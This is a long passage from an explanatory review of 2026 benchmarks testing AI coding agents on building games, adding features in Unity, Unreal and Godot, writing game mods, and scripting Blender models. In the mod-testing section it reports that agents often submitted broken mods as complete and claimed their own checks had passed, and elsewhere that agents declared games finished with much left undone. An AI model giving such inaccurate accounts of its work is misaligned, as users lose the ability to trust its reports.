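The result for Unreal is surprising because its average in the main study was lower than Defold's and Roblox Studio's. That average was probably lower because Unreal's own ten games were bigger, averaging 3.2 scenes compared with 2.1 for Defold's, and had a longer route to the ending.

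Dong and colleagues attribute the lead to the extra checks that Unity and Unreal run before anyone plays. This fits the results fairly well, since Roblox Studio, the light engine that did best against the other two, also analyses scripts in its editor.

Kimi K3, running in Kimi Code, never played or looked at any of its games, so its only feedback was the engine's error messages. It scored 55.7 on Unity and 5.8 on Defold, where none of its games ran. No other combination of model and coding agent had a gap of more than 22 points between the two engines.

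Early checks may not be the whole explanation. Changing the engine also changes the programming language, tools and manual, and models have far more public C# and C++ code to learn from than GDScript, Godot's own language. The benefit also varies a lot. When *Coolant Cargo* moved from Roblox Studio to Unreal, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 83.0 to 90.0, the maximum, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score in its own harness rose from 10.0 to 87.9.

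### Why longer runs do not score higher

About nine in ten runs ended before the one-hour limit because the agent decided the game was done. The runs that reached the limit averaged only 16.3 points out of 90, and in most of them the agent was stuck or repeating itself.

The amount of work varied enormously. On Unreal, where every change means a slow compilation, one combination averaged 295 steps, and the text that the model read and wrote reached 65 million tokens (word fragments). Many runs on Godot used under 300,000 tokens. Games that took about the same amount of work scored anywhere from near zero to 80, and in the sample that Dong and colleagues plotted, no game that averaged more than 200 steps reached 40 points. A long run is often a sign of trouble, because an agent that can't get its game to work keeps trying. The extra steps themselves probably do no harm.

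*GameCraft-Bench*, Luo and colleagues' test of 140 Godot games, had found something similar in June. The model MiMo-V2.5-Pro typically made 128 tool calls per game, but the number of calls was almost unrelated to the score.

The agents rarely played the games they were making. In CEGame-Bench, starting the game, pressing keys and looking at the screen made up at most 13.3% of the steps for any combination, and only 2.4% for Claude Opus 5. The agents therefore decided that a game was finished mainly because they had written the code and seen it compile.

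Looking at the game more often isn't enough by itself, because an agent also has to recognise what is wrong and be able to fix it. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both in Codex, spent the same share of their steps on playing and viewing, but their scores were 30 points apart. In *GameCraft-Bench*, Kimi K2.6 looked at each of its games about 21 times and GPT-5.5 only about twice, but GPT-5.5 still scored higher.

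### What engineers achieved with coding agents

Before testing any models, Dong and colleagues had engineers build a reference version of every game from the same starter project, with help from coding agents. Each version took an engineer 6 to 14 hours. The reference versions averaged 96.4 out of 100, and all of them counted as solved. GPT-6 Astra, working alone, averaged 71.4.

The reference scores are high partly because Dong and colleagues accepted a game into the test only if its reference version scored at least 90, and they rewrote several that missed this or another requirement. The references are therefore not a fair sample of what engineers achieve with agents, but they rule out impossible games or overly strict checks as the reason the agents failed.

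It is harder to say what the engineers added. They had many more hours, but Dong and colleagues argue that time can't explain the gap, since most agents stopped before their single hour was over. This argument is only partly convincing, because an agent that knows it has an hour may plan a smaller game, and nobody tested the agents with ten hours. Still, an agent that hands in a game nobody can finish, with time left, has misjudged its own work, a mistake an engineer catches by playing the game. Adding playtesting and repair raised the scores of three of the weaker combinations within the same hour, which suggests that better checking would close some of the gap.

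The engineers always worked with agents, so the comparison can't show how much time the agents saved or how well the engineers would have done alone. It does suggest that in October 2026 a person directing an agent could make a complete small game, but the same kind of agent working alone usually could not.

### Mean scores and games solved

The best agent in *GameCraft-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.7, got an average score of 41.46%. Luo and colleagues scored every game against a list of up to 24 requirements, so the average doesn't show how many games the agent completed. An agent could get that average by making 140 mediocre games, or by making 58 perfect ones and 82 that didn't start. When the benchmark came out in June, Backlist, a website that picks out posts from one person's Twitter feed, wrongly reported that the best agent "solves only 41.5%" of the games. The mistake is easy to make because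 Luo and colleagues' leaderboard gives the scores as percentages.

Three other papers from 2026 also report mean scores. *SWE-Game* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had agents build Godot games and move them to Unity. *Spec2Game* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used Pygame, a Python library for simple 2D games that has no editor and is not a professional engine. *AutoUE* (Yin, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-agent system that makes small 3D games in Unreal. Of all these papers, only CEGame-Bench also reports how many games could be finished.

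| Test | Engine | Best mean score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEGame-Bench | Five engines | 65.0 of 90 | GPT-6 Astra |
| *SWE-Game*, from a short brief | Godot | 50.4 of 100 | Claude Opus 5 |
| *SWE-Game*, from a design document | Godot | 59.7 of 100 | Claude Opus 5 |
| *SWE-Game*, from an unfinished project | Godot | 54.1 of 100 | Claude Opus 5 |
| *SWE-Game*, moving a game | Godot to Unity | 72.4 of 100 | Claude Opus 5 |
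| *GameCraft-Bench* | Godot | 41.5 of 100 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| *Spec2Game* | Pygame | 77.3 of 100 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| *AutoUE* | Unreal | 8.7 of 10 | Qwen-Plus |

These scores can't be ranked against one another, because the games and the marking differ too much.

*GameCraft-Bench* requires each agent to submit a game together with recorded key presses and mouse clicks that demonstrate it. A program replays these inputs, and a vision-language model scores the resulting images. The scoring is strict. Full marks require publishable quality, and a feature drawn mostly with plain shapes can earn at most half marks. Opus 4.7 scored 55.3 for mechanics but only 39.5 for the amount of content and 36.9 for art. Content and art make up 70% of the total, but even with equal weights it would have scored only about 43.6.

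DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score of 2.15 is a poor guide to how well it makes games. The score was low mainly because the model often failed to supply recordings that the program could replay, and a game with no replayable recordings scores zero. In CEGame-Bench, which needs no recordings, the same model in the same harness earned 34.2 of 90 points on Godot.

In *SWE-Game*, agents had to recreate 41 Godot games from a video and the original assets, along with a brief, a full design document or an unfinished project. With the full document, Opus 5 scored 91.9 for playability but only 33.0 for mechanics. For playability, the agent supplied key presses to show that its features worked, and an event counted only if it didn't also happen when nobody pressed anything. For mechanics, the test partly relied on key presses recorded in the original game, with the original timing. If the new character runs slightly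 faster than the original, it may miss a jump under this test, even though a person could easily adjust to the difference. The low mechanics score probably reflects a mixture of broken rules and harmless differences, which Chen and colleagues don't separate. The most common problem they found in Opus 5's work was that it left out something the requirements called for.

When porting games from Godot to Unity, the agent received the original source code, which already specified every rule and number. Opus 5 scored 90.5 for the structure of the Unity project, 65.9 for playability and 58.4 for visuals. GPT-5.6 Luna, which came second overall, scored 31.6 for visuals. The agents were therefore better at structuring the Unity project than at making the game look and play like the original. Total scores were higher for porting a game than for building one, but this doesn't prove that porting is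 easier, because the scoring emphasizes different things in each task.

The games in *Spec2Game* are much smaller, such as *Snake* or *Tetris* with altered rules. The models wrote each game in four files without being able to run or test it. Of 630 games, 387 passed every technical check, but 87 of those scored below 60 out of 100 for following the specification. The models averaged 80.8 for including the right objects, 45.7 for rules and 44.1 for goals and endings. As in CEGame-Bench, many games that ran had the wrong rules or no proper ending. Cai and colleagues also found that three models scored 18 points higher on average with a detailed specification than with a minimal one.

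*AutoUE* has the most impressive number but the weakest evidence. Its agents pick objects from a library of 858,000 ready-made 3D models, arrange them with Unreal's own layout tools and write the gameplay in C++. The 20 test games are very simple. In one, the player walks around a training yard, hits a dummy and picks up a weapon. Qwen-Plus, the same model that makes the games, gives the main score of 8.7 after reading the logs and code and looking at screenshots. A separate program runs each game, but it only sends commands to walk to an object or interact with it. A score from such a judge is weak evidence that a person could play the game through.

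Yin and colleagues' more useful finding is that none of the games compiled when the researchers took away either the agents' code templates, the rules about Unreal's quirks or the information about how modules depend on one another. Qwen-Plus is weaker than the best current models, which may not need the same help. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks for integration on Unreal in CEGame-Bench with only a starter project and a manual.

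### Rebuilding a game after playing it

*GameRecreationBench* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, November 2026), the newest test, gives the agent a working open-source game instead of a design document. The agent plays the game through its screen, keyboard and mouse, without seeing the code, and has to rebuild it in Godot. The test includes 100 games, 48 of them in 3D. Afterwards the agent plays set scenes in its own version, and GPT-6.1 Sol compares the recordings with the original.

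GPT-6 Astra had the highest mean score, 55.1 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 52.7 and Gemini 4 Argon with 51.8. GPT-6 Astra scored 75 or more on fewer than one game in five. The judge was also a GPT model. When Lu and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon mark a sample of the same games, it gave every system about six points more but ranked them in the same order, which suggests that the ranking was not due to a GPT judge favoring GPT models.

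The agents did best on the opening scenes of a game. GPT-6 Astra earned 69.9% of the points for those scenes and 45.7% for later levels, other modes and anything else that took more play to reach. This was mostly because the agents explored too little. The four leading systems rebuilt about 90% of the rules and events they encountered, but they encountered only a small part of each game. An agent's longest single play session typically lasted between 21 seconds and two and a half minutes, depending on the system.

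That explanation doesn't apply to CEGame-Bench, where the design document described the whole game and the agents still left parts out. In both tests, though, the agents stopped too early. In 691 of Lu and colleagues' 700 runs, the agent itself declared the work finished with most of the original game still unseen.

The October CEGame-Bench ranking may already be out of date. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Opus 5 by 26.7 points out of 90, but the newer Opus 5.5 was only 2.5 points out of 100 behind Astra when rebuilding games. The tasks are different, so these results can't show how much Opus improved.

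## How well do agents add features to an existing Godot, Unity or Unreal project?

A developer with a game in progress needs an agent that can add a double jump or a minimap, or fix a door that sticks, in an existing project with its own scenes, scripts and settings. Limited tasks like these are closer to daily work than making a whole game, and the developer can try out each change before asking for the next. When Dong and colleagues tested agents on making whole games, only 16% of runs reached a working ending.

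An agent adding a feature to an existing project has less to write than when it builds a game from scratch, but it has to understand what is already there. Zhou and colleagues point out in *UnityBench-Mini3D* that a small change to a collision shape or to a link between files can break something elsewhere in the project. Small tasks are also easier to grade, because a researcher can state exactly what one feature must do and check it with a scripted test, without a vision-language judge.

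### CraftBench-UE: 70 tasks in Unreal

In September 2026, Wu and colleagues tested seven models on 70 tasks in Unreal Engine 5.8. The agent had to write C++ in 33 tasks, make or change Blueprints and other binary assets in 25, and script the editor with Python in 12, for example to create and save a level containing six named objects. The team's artists, designers and engineers proposed jobs they themselves give to agents.

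Each agent worked in Claude Code, with one attempt and 40 minutes per task. When it finished, a program copied its saved files into a fresh copy of the starting project, so the agent got no credit for anything that existed only in the open editor. The program then compiled the project and, depending on the task, inspected the saved assets or ran the game at a fixed 60 steps a second and measured what happened. For every task, Wu and colleagues had confirmed that a reference solution passed and that the untouched project failed.

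The agents controlled the editor through one of two MCP tool sets, Unreal MCP or Aura MCP, the second of which is made by the researchers' own organisation. For C++, they also worked with only files and the command line. The table shows the share of attempts that passed every check within the time limit, averaged over the seven models.

| Tasks | Files and command line only | Unreal MCP | Aura MCP |
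|---|---|---|---|
| C++ (33) | 77.9% | 86.1% | 87.9% |
| Blueprint and other assets (25) | – | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| Editor scripting (12) | – | 73.8% | 78.6% |
| Ten paired tasks, C++ version | 64.3% | 65.7% | 71.4% |
| Ten paired tasks, Blueprint version | – | 35.7% | 28.6% |

The seven models did not include Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5, so the best agents of the time might have scored higher. But the projects were simple. Fifty tasks started from Unreal's standard Third Person template and the other 20 from a template the researchers made, so the agents had far less existing code to understand or break than they would in a game that a team has worked on for years.

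An agent that succeeds on 88% of individual features can still do poorly on whole games. If each feature had an independent 88% chance of working, ten features would all work only 28% of the time. A developer can avoid this build-up of faults by testing each feature before adding the next.

### The same feature in C++ and in Blueprint

In the ten paired tasks in the table, agents add the same gameplay features in C++ and in Blueprint. Both versions start from the same template and must pass the same tests in the running game. The completion rate was higher in C++ than in Blueprint by 30.0 percentage points with Unreal MCP and by 42.9 points with Aura MCP. All seven models did better in C++ with both tool sets.

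The Blueprint versions had to pass an extra inspection of the saved assets, but this did not cause the gap, because the results stayed the same when Wu and colleagues counted only the tests in the running game. Another 17 Blueprint attempts produced a correct feature after the deadline. Counting them would raise the Blueprint rates to 45.7% and 42.9%, still well below the C++ rates.

With either tool set, the agents succeeded in 97.1% of attempts at five small Blueprint jobs, such as printing a message or repairing a specified fault. They had trouble when several parts of a feature had to work together. Models have probably also seen far more C++ than Blueprint graphs in training, since Blueprints are stored in binary files, but the test cannot measure how much this matters.

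In the gliding task, for example, the character must fall more slowly while a reserve called Power runs down, then fall normally once Power is empty. The seven models made 14 attempts at the Blueprint version. In seven of those attempts, the saved assets passed inspection and the ability switched on, but the character did not glide as required. Power ran down correctly in six of those seven, so a test that checked only the Power value could have passed them. The reports do not show whether the seven failures had a common cause.

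The other paired tasks had similar failures. In four attempts, burning ground did not deal repeated damage, and in another, a damage ability left the character's health unchanged. Among the Blueprint versions that agents finished in time and that passed the asset inspection, 42.2% of those made with Unreal MCP and 50.0% of those made with Aura MCP failed in the running game.

### What control of the editor adds

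Access to the Unreal editor through Unreal MCP or Aura MCP raised the completion rate on C++ tasks by 8 to 10 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the 23 tasks with no Blueprint version, where completion rose from 83.9% to 95.0% with either tool set. On the ten features that also had a Blueprint version, Unreal MCP made almost no difference and Aura MCP added seven points.

The tool sets differed more in cost than in results. The first request to the model was typically four times as long with Aura as with Unreal MCP, probably because it contained descriptions of 176 tools. With Unreal MCP, the agent looks tools up as it needs them. In the C++ sessions with complete billing records, Aura typically cost 2.2 times as much as Unreal MCP, although DeepSeek V4 Pro usually cost less with Aura.

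An agent connected to the editor can also start the game and take measurements, such as the character's speed or remaining Power. Agents read back the saved assets in 85% of Blueprint attempts with Unreal MCP and 94% with Aura, but they took measurements from the running game in only 14% and 17%, respectively. This is partly because Wu and colleagues told the agents to playtest at most once, since some had got stuck in repeated playtests during early trials.

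Models that playtested more did not get better results. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most Blueprint tasks, 37 out of 50, without ever starting the game. GLM-5.3 Flash started it in 27 attempts and completed 19 tasks. A weaker model may have more reason to check its work, and a single playtest can miss a fault. In 15 attempts at the paired Blueprint tasks, the agent measured something in the running game and saved valid assets, but the feature failed the final tests.

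An edit can be wrong even if the editor accepts it. In 39 Blueprint attempts that used Unreal MCP and finished in time, the agent hit at least one error while editing a graph and followed every error with an edit that the editor accepted. Sixteen of those attempts still failed.

An index of the links between a Unity project's files can help an agent navigate the project. Gu and colleagues tested their index on 28 questions about two games. The agent used 53% fewer tokens and 52% less time with the index than with ordinary search tools. The researchers did not grade the answers, so the result does not show that the index makes an agent's changes more reliable.

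### Code written without a compiler

An agent can usually compile its code, read the errors and try again. *Knowledge-Conditioned, Single-Pass LLM Synthesis of Executable Unity Game Scenes* (Liu and Tatar, 2026) tested four small open-weight models without this help. The models wrote each Unity script in a single pass, without seeing the Unity project or any error messages. Each script had to build a playable scene around one of 26 goals, such as rescuing someone or moving past guards unseen.

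None of the 10,400 scripts produced a scene that ran. Many compiled but lacked the entry point that the test program needed to start them. A format check rejected many others before they reached the compiler.

The compiler reported 90,673 errors in the rest. Liu and Tatar separated mistakes about Unity, such as using a component that does not exist, from plain programming mistakes, such as a missing semicolon. One model, Codestral 22B, produced 76% of all the errors, mostly faulty punctuation, so the totals are a poor guide to how the other three performed. But all four models used types that did not exist, which caused 12,297 errors.

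In one attempt at a stealth scene, Qwen3-Coder-30B planned six components, including one called GuardAI to control a guard, and then wrote a script that attached them to the characters. It never wrote the components, so the compiler reported 31 errors, one for each place where the script referred to one of them. Goals that depend on physics or on what characters can see tended to produce this kind of error, while the scripts for capturing an opponent failed mostly because of ordinary syntax errors.

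The four models have between 7 and 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They are much weaker than the leading models, so the failure of every script is weak evidence of what a current agent would write in one pass. The test does show why an agent needs access to the project, because a plausible name like GuardAI is useless unless something in the project has that name.

### Larger projects and multiplayer games

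Stronger models seldom submit code that fails to compile if they can compile it first. *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven combinations of model, harness and reasoning setting on C++ tasks in Unreal, and only 24 of 1,210 submissions failed to compile. Most submissions compiled and ran but failed at least one test.

La and colleagues took nine public Unreal projects, removed working features and asked agents to write them again from a description. The 110 tasks are fairly large, with reference solutions that add a median of 389 lines. Claude Fable 5 solved 46.4% of them. GPT-5.5 came next with 34.5%, though the difference could be due to chance. Forty-three of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

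Many of the failures involved multiplayer. In an online game, one copy of the program, the server, holds the official state and sends updates to each player's copy, the client. A character's health can be correct on the server while a player's screen still shows the old value. Of the 348 submissions that passed every test on a single copy of the game, 64 failed when tested on a client.

One task concerns a survival game in which up to four players fight waves of enemies, with pauses between rounds for buying equipment. Five of the eleven agents passed nine of the ten tests. None of the eleven passed the test that ran two rounds over a network. In six submissions, a client started the pause, which only the server is allowed to do. A developer who tried the game alone could easily miss this bug.

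Fable 5's 46.4% is far below the 77.9% to 87.9% for C++ in CraftBench-UE. The models differ, but the tasks probably explain most of the gap. La and colleagues used existing games instead of templates, and 71 of their tasks involve a networked session. They also told the agents not to run the game, so they could learn only from the code and the compiler. In one respect, the tasks may be easier than a request for something new. Luo and colleagues point out in their survey that an agent restoring a removed function still has the surrounding scene, which can contain clues to what the function did.

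*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, September 2026) tests small and large projects separately. In each of its 72 Godot tasks, the agent must add one mechanic to a small game, several mechanics that affect one another, or a mechanic to a real project. The real projects average about 17,600 lines of code. The table gives the share of tasks that four of the twelve models each solved in Claude Code.

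| Model | One mechanic | Several mechanics | Real project | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.9% | 53.6% | 43.5% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 61.9% | 50.0% | 21.7% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1% | 35.7% | 34.8% | 41.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 42.9% | 13.0% | 36.1% |

All twelve models did worse in real projects than in small games with one mechanic. Kimi K3's success rate fell by three quarters, while Opus 5's fell by less than a third. The solutions for real projects are also about five times as long, so the amount of existing code is not the only cause of the drop.

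### A feature that works once

Che and colleagues check the rules at every step of the game's simulation and in several situations. In one task, the character must climb low steps from any direction but nothing taller. The agent can try a sample level where the character approaches a step from one side. In one hidden test, the character approaches from the opposite side, and a wall too high to climb stands farther along.

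These extra situations exposed most of the failures. Che and colleagues took 488 solutions that had failed the full test and graded them again using only the sample level, and 418 of them (85.7%) passed. A developer who tries a new feature once, in the level where the agent built it, could therefore accept most of the broken ones. Testing in all the situations but checking only the end of each run would have let through 13.1% of the failed solutions.

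In about three quarters of the failed situations, the game ran but broke one of its rules. Agents usually handled Godot's built-in clock and physics correctly, but had more trouble with timing, movement through space and decisions that a character must stick to over many frames.

Results also varied between attempts. Qwen 3.8 Max solved 62.5% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 27.8% all three times. Asking again can therefore help if the developer can tell which version works.

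Che and colleagues blocked internet access in the main test. When they allowed it for the tasks in real projects, four of five agents found the original source code online, and all four scored higher. A high score on a public project may therefore partly reflect copying.

### Tasks that depend on pictures and space

Chi and colleagues' *GameDevBench* covers more visual work. In the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, the best agent, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 53.8% of the 333 Godot tasks. Across eight models, agents solved an average of 51.4% of the tasks about game rules and behaviour, 38.4% of those about 3D graphics, 33.0% about 2D graphics and 32.0% about menus and other interfaces.

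Chi and colleagues think the main reason is poor visual understanding. But they also saw agents make mistakes about how Godot works, such as attaching objects at the wrong level of its scene tree or leaving out a signal. Kimi K2.5 scored 91.3% on a test of building web pages from pictures, but without visual feedback it solved only 18.9% of the tasks, so skill with web design did not carry over to Godot.

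Visual feedback helped most models. With screenshots of the editor and instructions for recording video of the game, GPT-5.4 improved from 41.1% to 52.0%, at up to 3.3 times the cost. Gemini 3 Pro gained only 3.7 points. For two smaller models, video alone worked better than video with screenshots. GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, scored 36.9% with neither, 43.2% with video and 39.0% with both. Video may be more useful because it shows movement and what the player's camera sees, while screenshots show only the editor.

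These scores are probably out of date, because Chi and colleagues tested no models as recent as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The scores may also be too high, because the tasks come from public tutorials, and Zhou and colleagues warn that models may have seen such solutions in training.

Zhou and colleagues instead had Unity experts write new tasks for *UnityBench-Mini3D*. The benchmark has 77 tasks in existing Unity projects, with 1,178 hidden tests. The score is the average share of tests passed, so an agent gets credit for a feature that only partly works. The average score was 80.9% on easy tasks, 35.2% on hard ones and 57.7% overall, but these scores don't measure how many tasks agents fully completed.

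Agents handled some visual tasks well. In Codely, a harness with special tools for the Unity editor, Claude Opus 5 scored 87.0% on particles and shaders but 49.0% on scene construction (arranging objects, terrain and routes under given constraints). Scene construction was also the weakest of the six main skills for Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and Grok 4.6. Agents may do well on effects partly because they can set them up with numbers and code. The tests check those settings and how the project behaves, so an explosion could pass and still look poor.

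### Adding to a game that is already on sale

A mod is an add-on that changes a released game. Its author usually does not control the game's code, so the mod has to fit the game as it is. *GameSWE* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents on 150 mod tasks for 12 games, including *Minecraft*, *Stardew Valley* and *RimWorld*. In 100 tasks the agent received a faulty mod and bug reports, and in the other 50 it had to write a new mod.

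The agents could not run the games. After they finished, a program loaded each mod into the real game, with any other mods it needed, and carried out actions such as saving, dying and restarting the server. A task counted as solved only if every test passed. The overall score gives each game equal weight.

| Model | Repairs | New mods | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.0% | 56.0% | 69.0% |
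| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% | 44.0% | 61.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 61.0% | 26.0% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 56.0% | 22.0% | 44.9% |

All seven models did better at repairing existing mods than at writing new ones. A typical repair changes 54 lines, while a typical new mod needs about 380, so size alone could explain much of the difference. An agent repairing a mod also has working examples of how to communicate with the game, while an agent writing a new one has to work this out from the documentation.

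Success rates also varied by game. GPT-6 Astra solved every *Minecraft* task but no *Palworld* tasks, while Opus 5.5 solved 93.3% of the *Minecraft* tasks and 40.0% of the *Palworld* tasks. All the *Palworld* tasks were for new mods, which probably explains some of the gap.

Many failures occurred where the new code connected to the game. Four of GPT-6 Astra's *RimWorld* mods did not compile because they used functions or options that the game does not have, the same kind of mistake that Liu and Tatar found in much smaller models. In *Balatro*, a card game, DeepSeek's mod was supposed to add three joker cards. It first checked whether the tool for adding them was a function, but the mod loader defines that tool as another kind of object, so the check failed and the cards never appeared.

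More often, the mod loaded and ran but did not handle every situation that can arise in a game. GPT-6 Astra's fix for a *Don't Starve Together* mod passed 18 of 19 tests. The mod has an option that lets players repair a type of statue with marble, but they could not repair statues saved before they switched the option on.

The agents usually did not detect their failures. In 70% of the 617 unsolved attempts, the agent submitted its mod as complete, and in at least 31% it reported that its own checks had passed. GPT-6 Astra reported passing checks in 33 of its 57 failures, and Opus 5.5 in 10 of its 47. Without the game, the agents could test their code only against their assumptions about how the game works.

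## Can language models make 3D models by scripting Blender?

In most of the tests so far, the agents received ready-made 3D models and pictures. A game with its own look needs its own objects, which a language model usually makes by writing a Python script for Blender.

The language model writes the script, which Blender runs to build the shape. The agent then has Blender produce pictures of the object, called renders, from several angles. It compares them with the request, corrects the script and runs it again.

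### A chair made of six boxes

This script builds a simple chair, with all lengths in metres.

```python
import bpy

seat_width, seat_thickness = 0.46, 0.04
leg_height, leg_width = 0.44, 0.04
back_height = 0.45

def box(name, size, centre):
    bpy.ops.mesh.primitive_cube_add(size=1, location=centre)
    bpy.context.object.name = name
    bpy.context.object.scale = size

box("seat", (seat_width, seat_width, seat_thickness),
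    (0, 0, leg_height + seat_thickness / 2))

offset = seat_width / 2 - leg_width / 2
for x in (-offset, offset):
    for y in (-offset, offset):
        box("leg", (leg_width, leg_width, leg_height),
            (x, y, leg_height / 2))

box("back", (seat_width, leg_width, back_height),
    (0, offset, leg_height + seat_thickness + back_height / 2))
```

Blender positions each box by its centre, so the script has to work out where every centre goes. The edge of the seat is 23 cm from the middle and a leg is 4 cm wide, so the centre of each leg belongs 21 cm from the middle.

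A model that writes out the four legs separately might forget to halve the width of the seat for one of them. The centre of that leg then lands 44 cm from the middle, leaving the leg detached, 19 cm beyond the edge of the seat. Blender reports no error, because nothing in the script requires the parts of the chair to touch. The stray leg may line up with the others when seen from one side, so the agent needs more than one view.

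A finished 3D model is a mesh, a surface made of connected polygons. If an artist stretches this chair's mesh to make it 30% wider, the legs get 30% wider too. Changing the seat width to 0.60 in the script widens the seat and back and moves the legs outwards, but the legs stay 4 cm thick. Neural 3D generators, which produce a mesh directly from a description or a picture, usually don't offer this control.

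A script can also choose an object's dimensions at random within limits, so one script can build any number of different chairs and rebuild any of them exactly from its random seed. In *3DCodeBench*, Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026) obtained 12,963 objects this way from generators for 212 kinds of object.

### LL3M and its six agents

Lu, Chen and colleagues (August 2025) reported in *LL3M* that a single model asked for a Blender script tended to write code that failed or built something crude. They therefore divided the work among six agents, each a language model with its own instructions.

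To model a chair, a planner splits the job into legs, back and seat. A retrieval agent looks up the relevant Blender documentation for each part, and a coding agent writes and runs the code. If Blender reports an error because a setting such as "Specular" has been renamed, the retrieval agent looks up the new name and the coding agent tries again.

Once the script runs, a critic uses a vision-language model to examine renders of the whole object. It might report that the legs are not attached to the seat and suggest moving them up. The coding agent makes the change, and a verification agent checks that the change was made. The sixth agent handles further requests from the user, which change only the relevant part of the script.

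The published examples include a piano with correctly grouped keys, a windmill, and a lantern with tassels, but they do not show how often the system fails. Lu and colleagues also found their objects more detailed than those of BlenderMCP, which connects a single model to Blender.

Looking things up before writing code helped other models too. In *BlenderRAG*, Rondelli, Pivi and Gabbrielli (2026) gave four models access to 500 expert-checked worked examples covering 50 kinds of object. The share of scripts that ran rose from 40.8% to 70.0%.

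MeshCoder (2025) starts from a point cloud, a set of points on an object's surface such as a scanner records, and turns it into Blender code with separate parts. *3DCodeEdit* (2026) notes that MeshCoder and LL3M both demonstrated changes to existing objects only through examples or on small sets. CodeGen-3D, a 2026 benchmark cited in *3DHarnessBench* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), tests Blender modelling both in a single attempt and over repeated rounds.

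### Connecting an agent to Blender

The newer tests mostly use one agent with an MCP connection to Blender. Independent programmers built the early connections, including BlenderMCP in 2025. Blender's developers have since made one, and Anthropic announced its official release for Claude in *Claude for Creative Work* in April 2026. Artists can use this connection to find faults in a whole scene, change many objects at once or have Claude add new tools to Blender's menus. It also works with other language models. Anthropic also donated money to the Blender project.

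*BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a connection to Blender with about a dozen functions. Agents could run Python, list the objects in a scene, read their properties and take a screenshot. They could also search online libraries and import models made by other people, so an object that an agent delivers "with Blender MCP" is not always one it modelled itself.

### 3DCodeBench: scripts that run and shapes that fall apart

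In June 2026, Gao and colleagues tested 12 models on 212 kinds of object, including animals, plants, furniture and kitchenware. The models worked from a written description in one half of the test and from four pictures in the other. Many of the objects are complicated, and the median reference script is 387 lines long.

People then compared the results in pairs on a public website, without knowing which model had made which. Both objects appeared in plain grey so that voters would judge only the shape, and voters could rotate them and zoom in. The ratings in the table are based on about 3,100 votes and average 1,000. The other columns give the share of scripts that produced an object on the first attempt and after the retries described below.

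| Model | Human rating | Ran at first | Ran after retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,163 | 90.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,147 | 69.8% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,119 | 47.9% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,074 | 86.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,039 | 54.7% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,015 | 80.4% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,006 | 91.0% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 952 | 55.4% | 97.6% |
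| GPT-5.4 mini | 951 | 73.1% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 877 | 58.0% | 92.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 859 | 53.5% | 92.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 799 | 50.2% | – |

On this scale, GPT-5.5 should win about 71 of 100 votes against Opus 4.7, but only 52 of 100 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The website showed only objects from scripts that ran, so failed scripts didn't lower a model's rating. This is how Gemini 3.5 Flash came third even though more than half its scripts failed at first, while Opus 4.7, whose scripts failed least often at first, came seventh.

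About 90% of the failures happened because a script used a function or setting that had changed in Blender 5.0. When a script failed, the model tried again from scratch. If that failed too, it had up to two chances to correct the script using Blender's error message. On average, the share of scripts that ran rose from 69.2% to 97.2%.

The error messages account for only part of the gain. Gao and colleagues report which step rescued each script for nine of the models, and more than half of the rescues came from trying again. Of the 942 rescued scripts, 549 worked on the fresh attempt, before the model had seen any error message.

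A script that runs can still build a poor object. In Gao and colleagues' examples, which include a fish, a lobster and a bathroom sink, the models usually got the outline roughly right. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's objects were often in disconnected pieces, and Opus 4.7's contained simple shapes floating in the air.

Nine of the models also worked in coding harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex, with 10 to 15 minutes for each object. Almost all the scripts then ran, but the shapes were no closer to the originals than those from a single attempt. The instructions probably explain much of this. The agents had to keep going until the script ran and produced a mesh, and their helper program for running Blender returned text but no pictures. An agent that stopped as soon as it had a mesh had followed its instructions, even if parts of the object were floating.

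### Late-2026 models and edits to existing objects

All the models in 3DCodeBench are now old. *3DCodeEdit*, from October 2026, tests newer ones on a different task, editing an existing Blender script. The researchers wrote 2,592 requests for changes to 108 objects, such as making the backrest of an armchair taller or turning the armchair into a rocking chair. Each model had one attempt at each request and could not run the script or see the object.

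Gemini 3.8 Flash then used a checklist to compare renders from before and after the change. An edit succeeded only if it passed every item, including one requiring the rest of the object to stay recognisable. The table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded.

| Kind of edit | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 4 Argon | Mean of 17 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change one dimension or position | 96.5 | 95.6 | 94.7 | 82.9 |
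| Rebuild one part | 76.9 | 71.3 | 67.4 | 43.5 |
| Rebuild two parts | 64.4 | 65.3 | 54.2 | 32.0 |
| Rearrange the structure | 58.6 | 59.3 | 41.0 | 24.6 |
| Redesign in another style | 52.5 | 57.6 | 41.0 | 16.8 |
| Build a scene around the object | 70.8 | 65.7 | 53.0 | 22.5 |
| All edits | 69.9 | 69.1 | 58.5 | 37.1 |

Exact edits through code are therefore dependable for a single dimension, where the best language models almost always succeed, but much less so when several parts have to change together.

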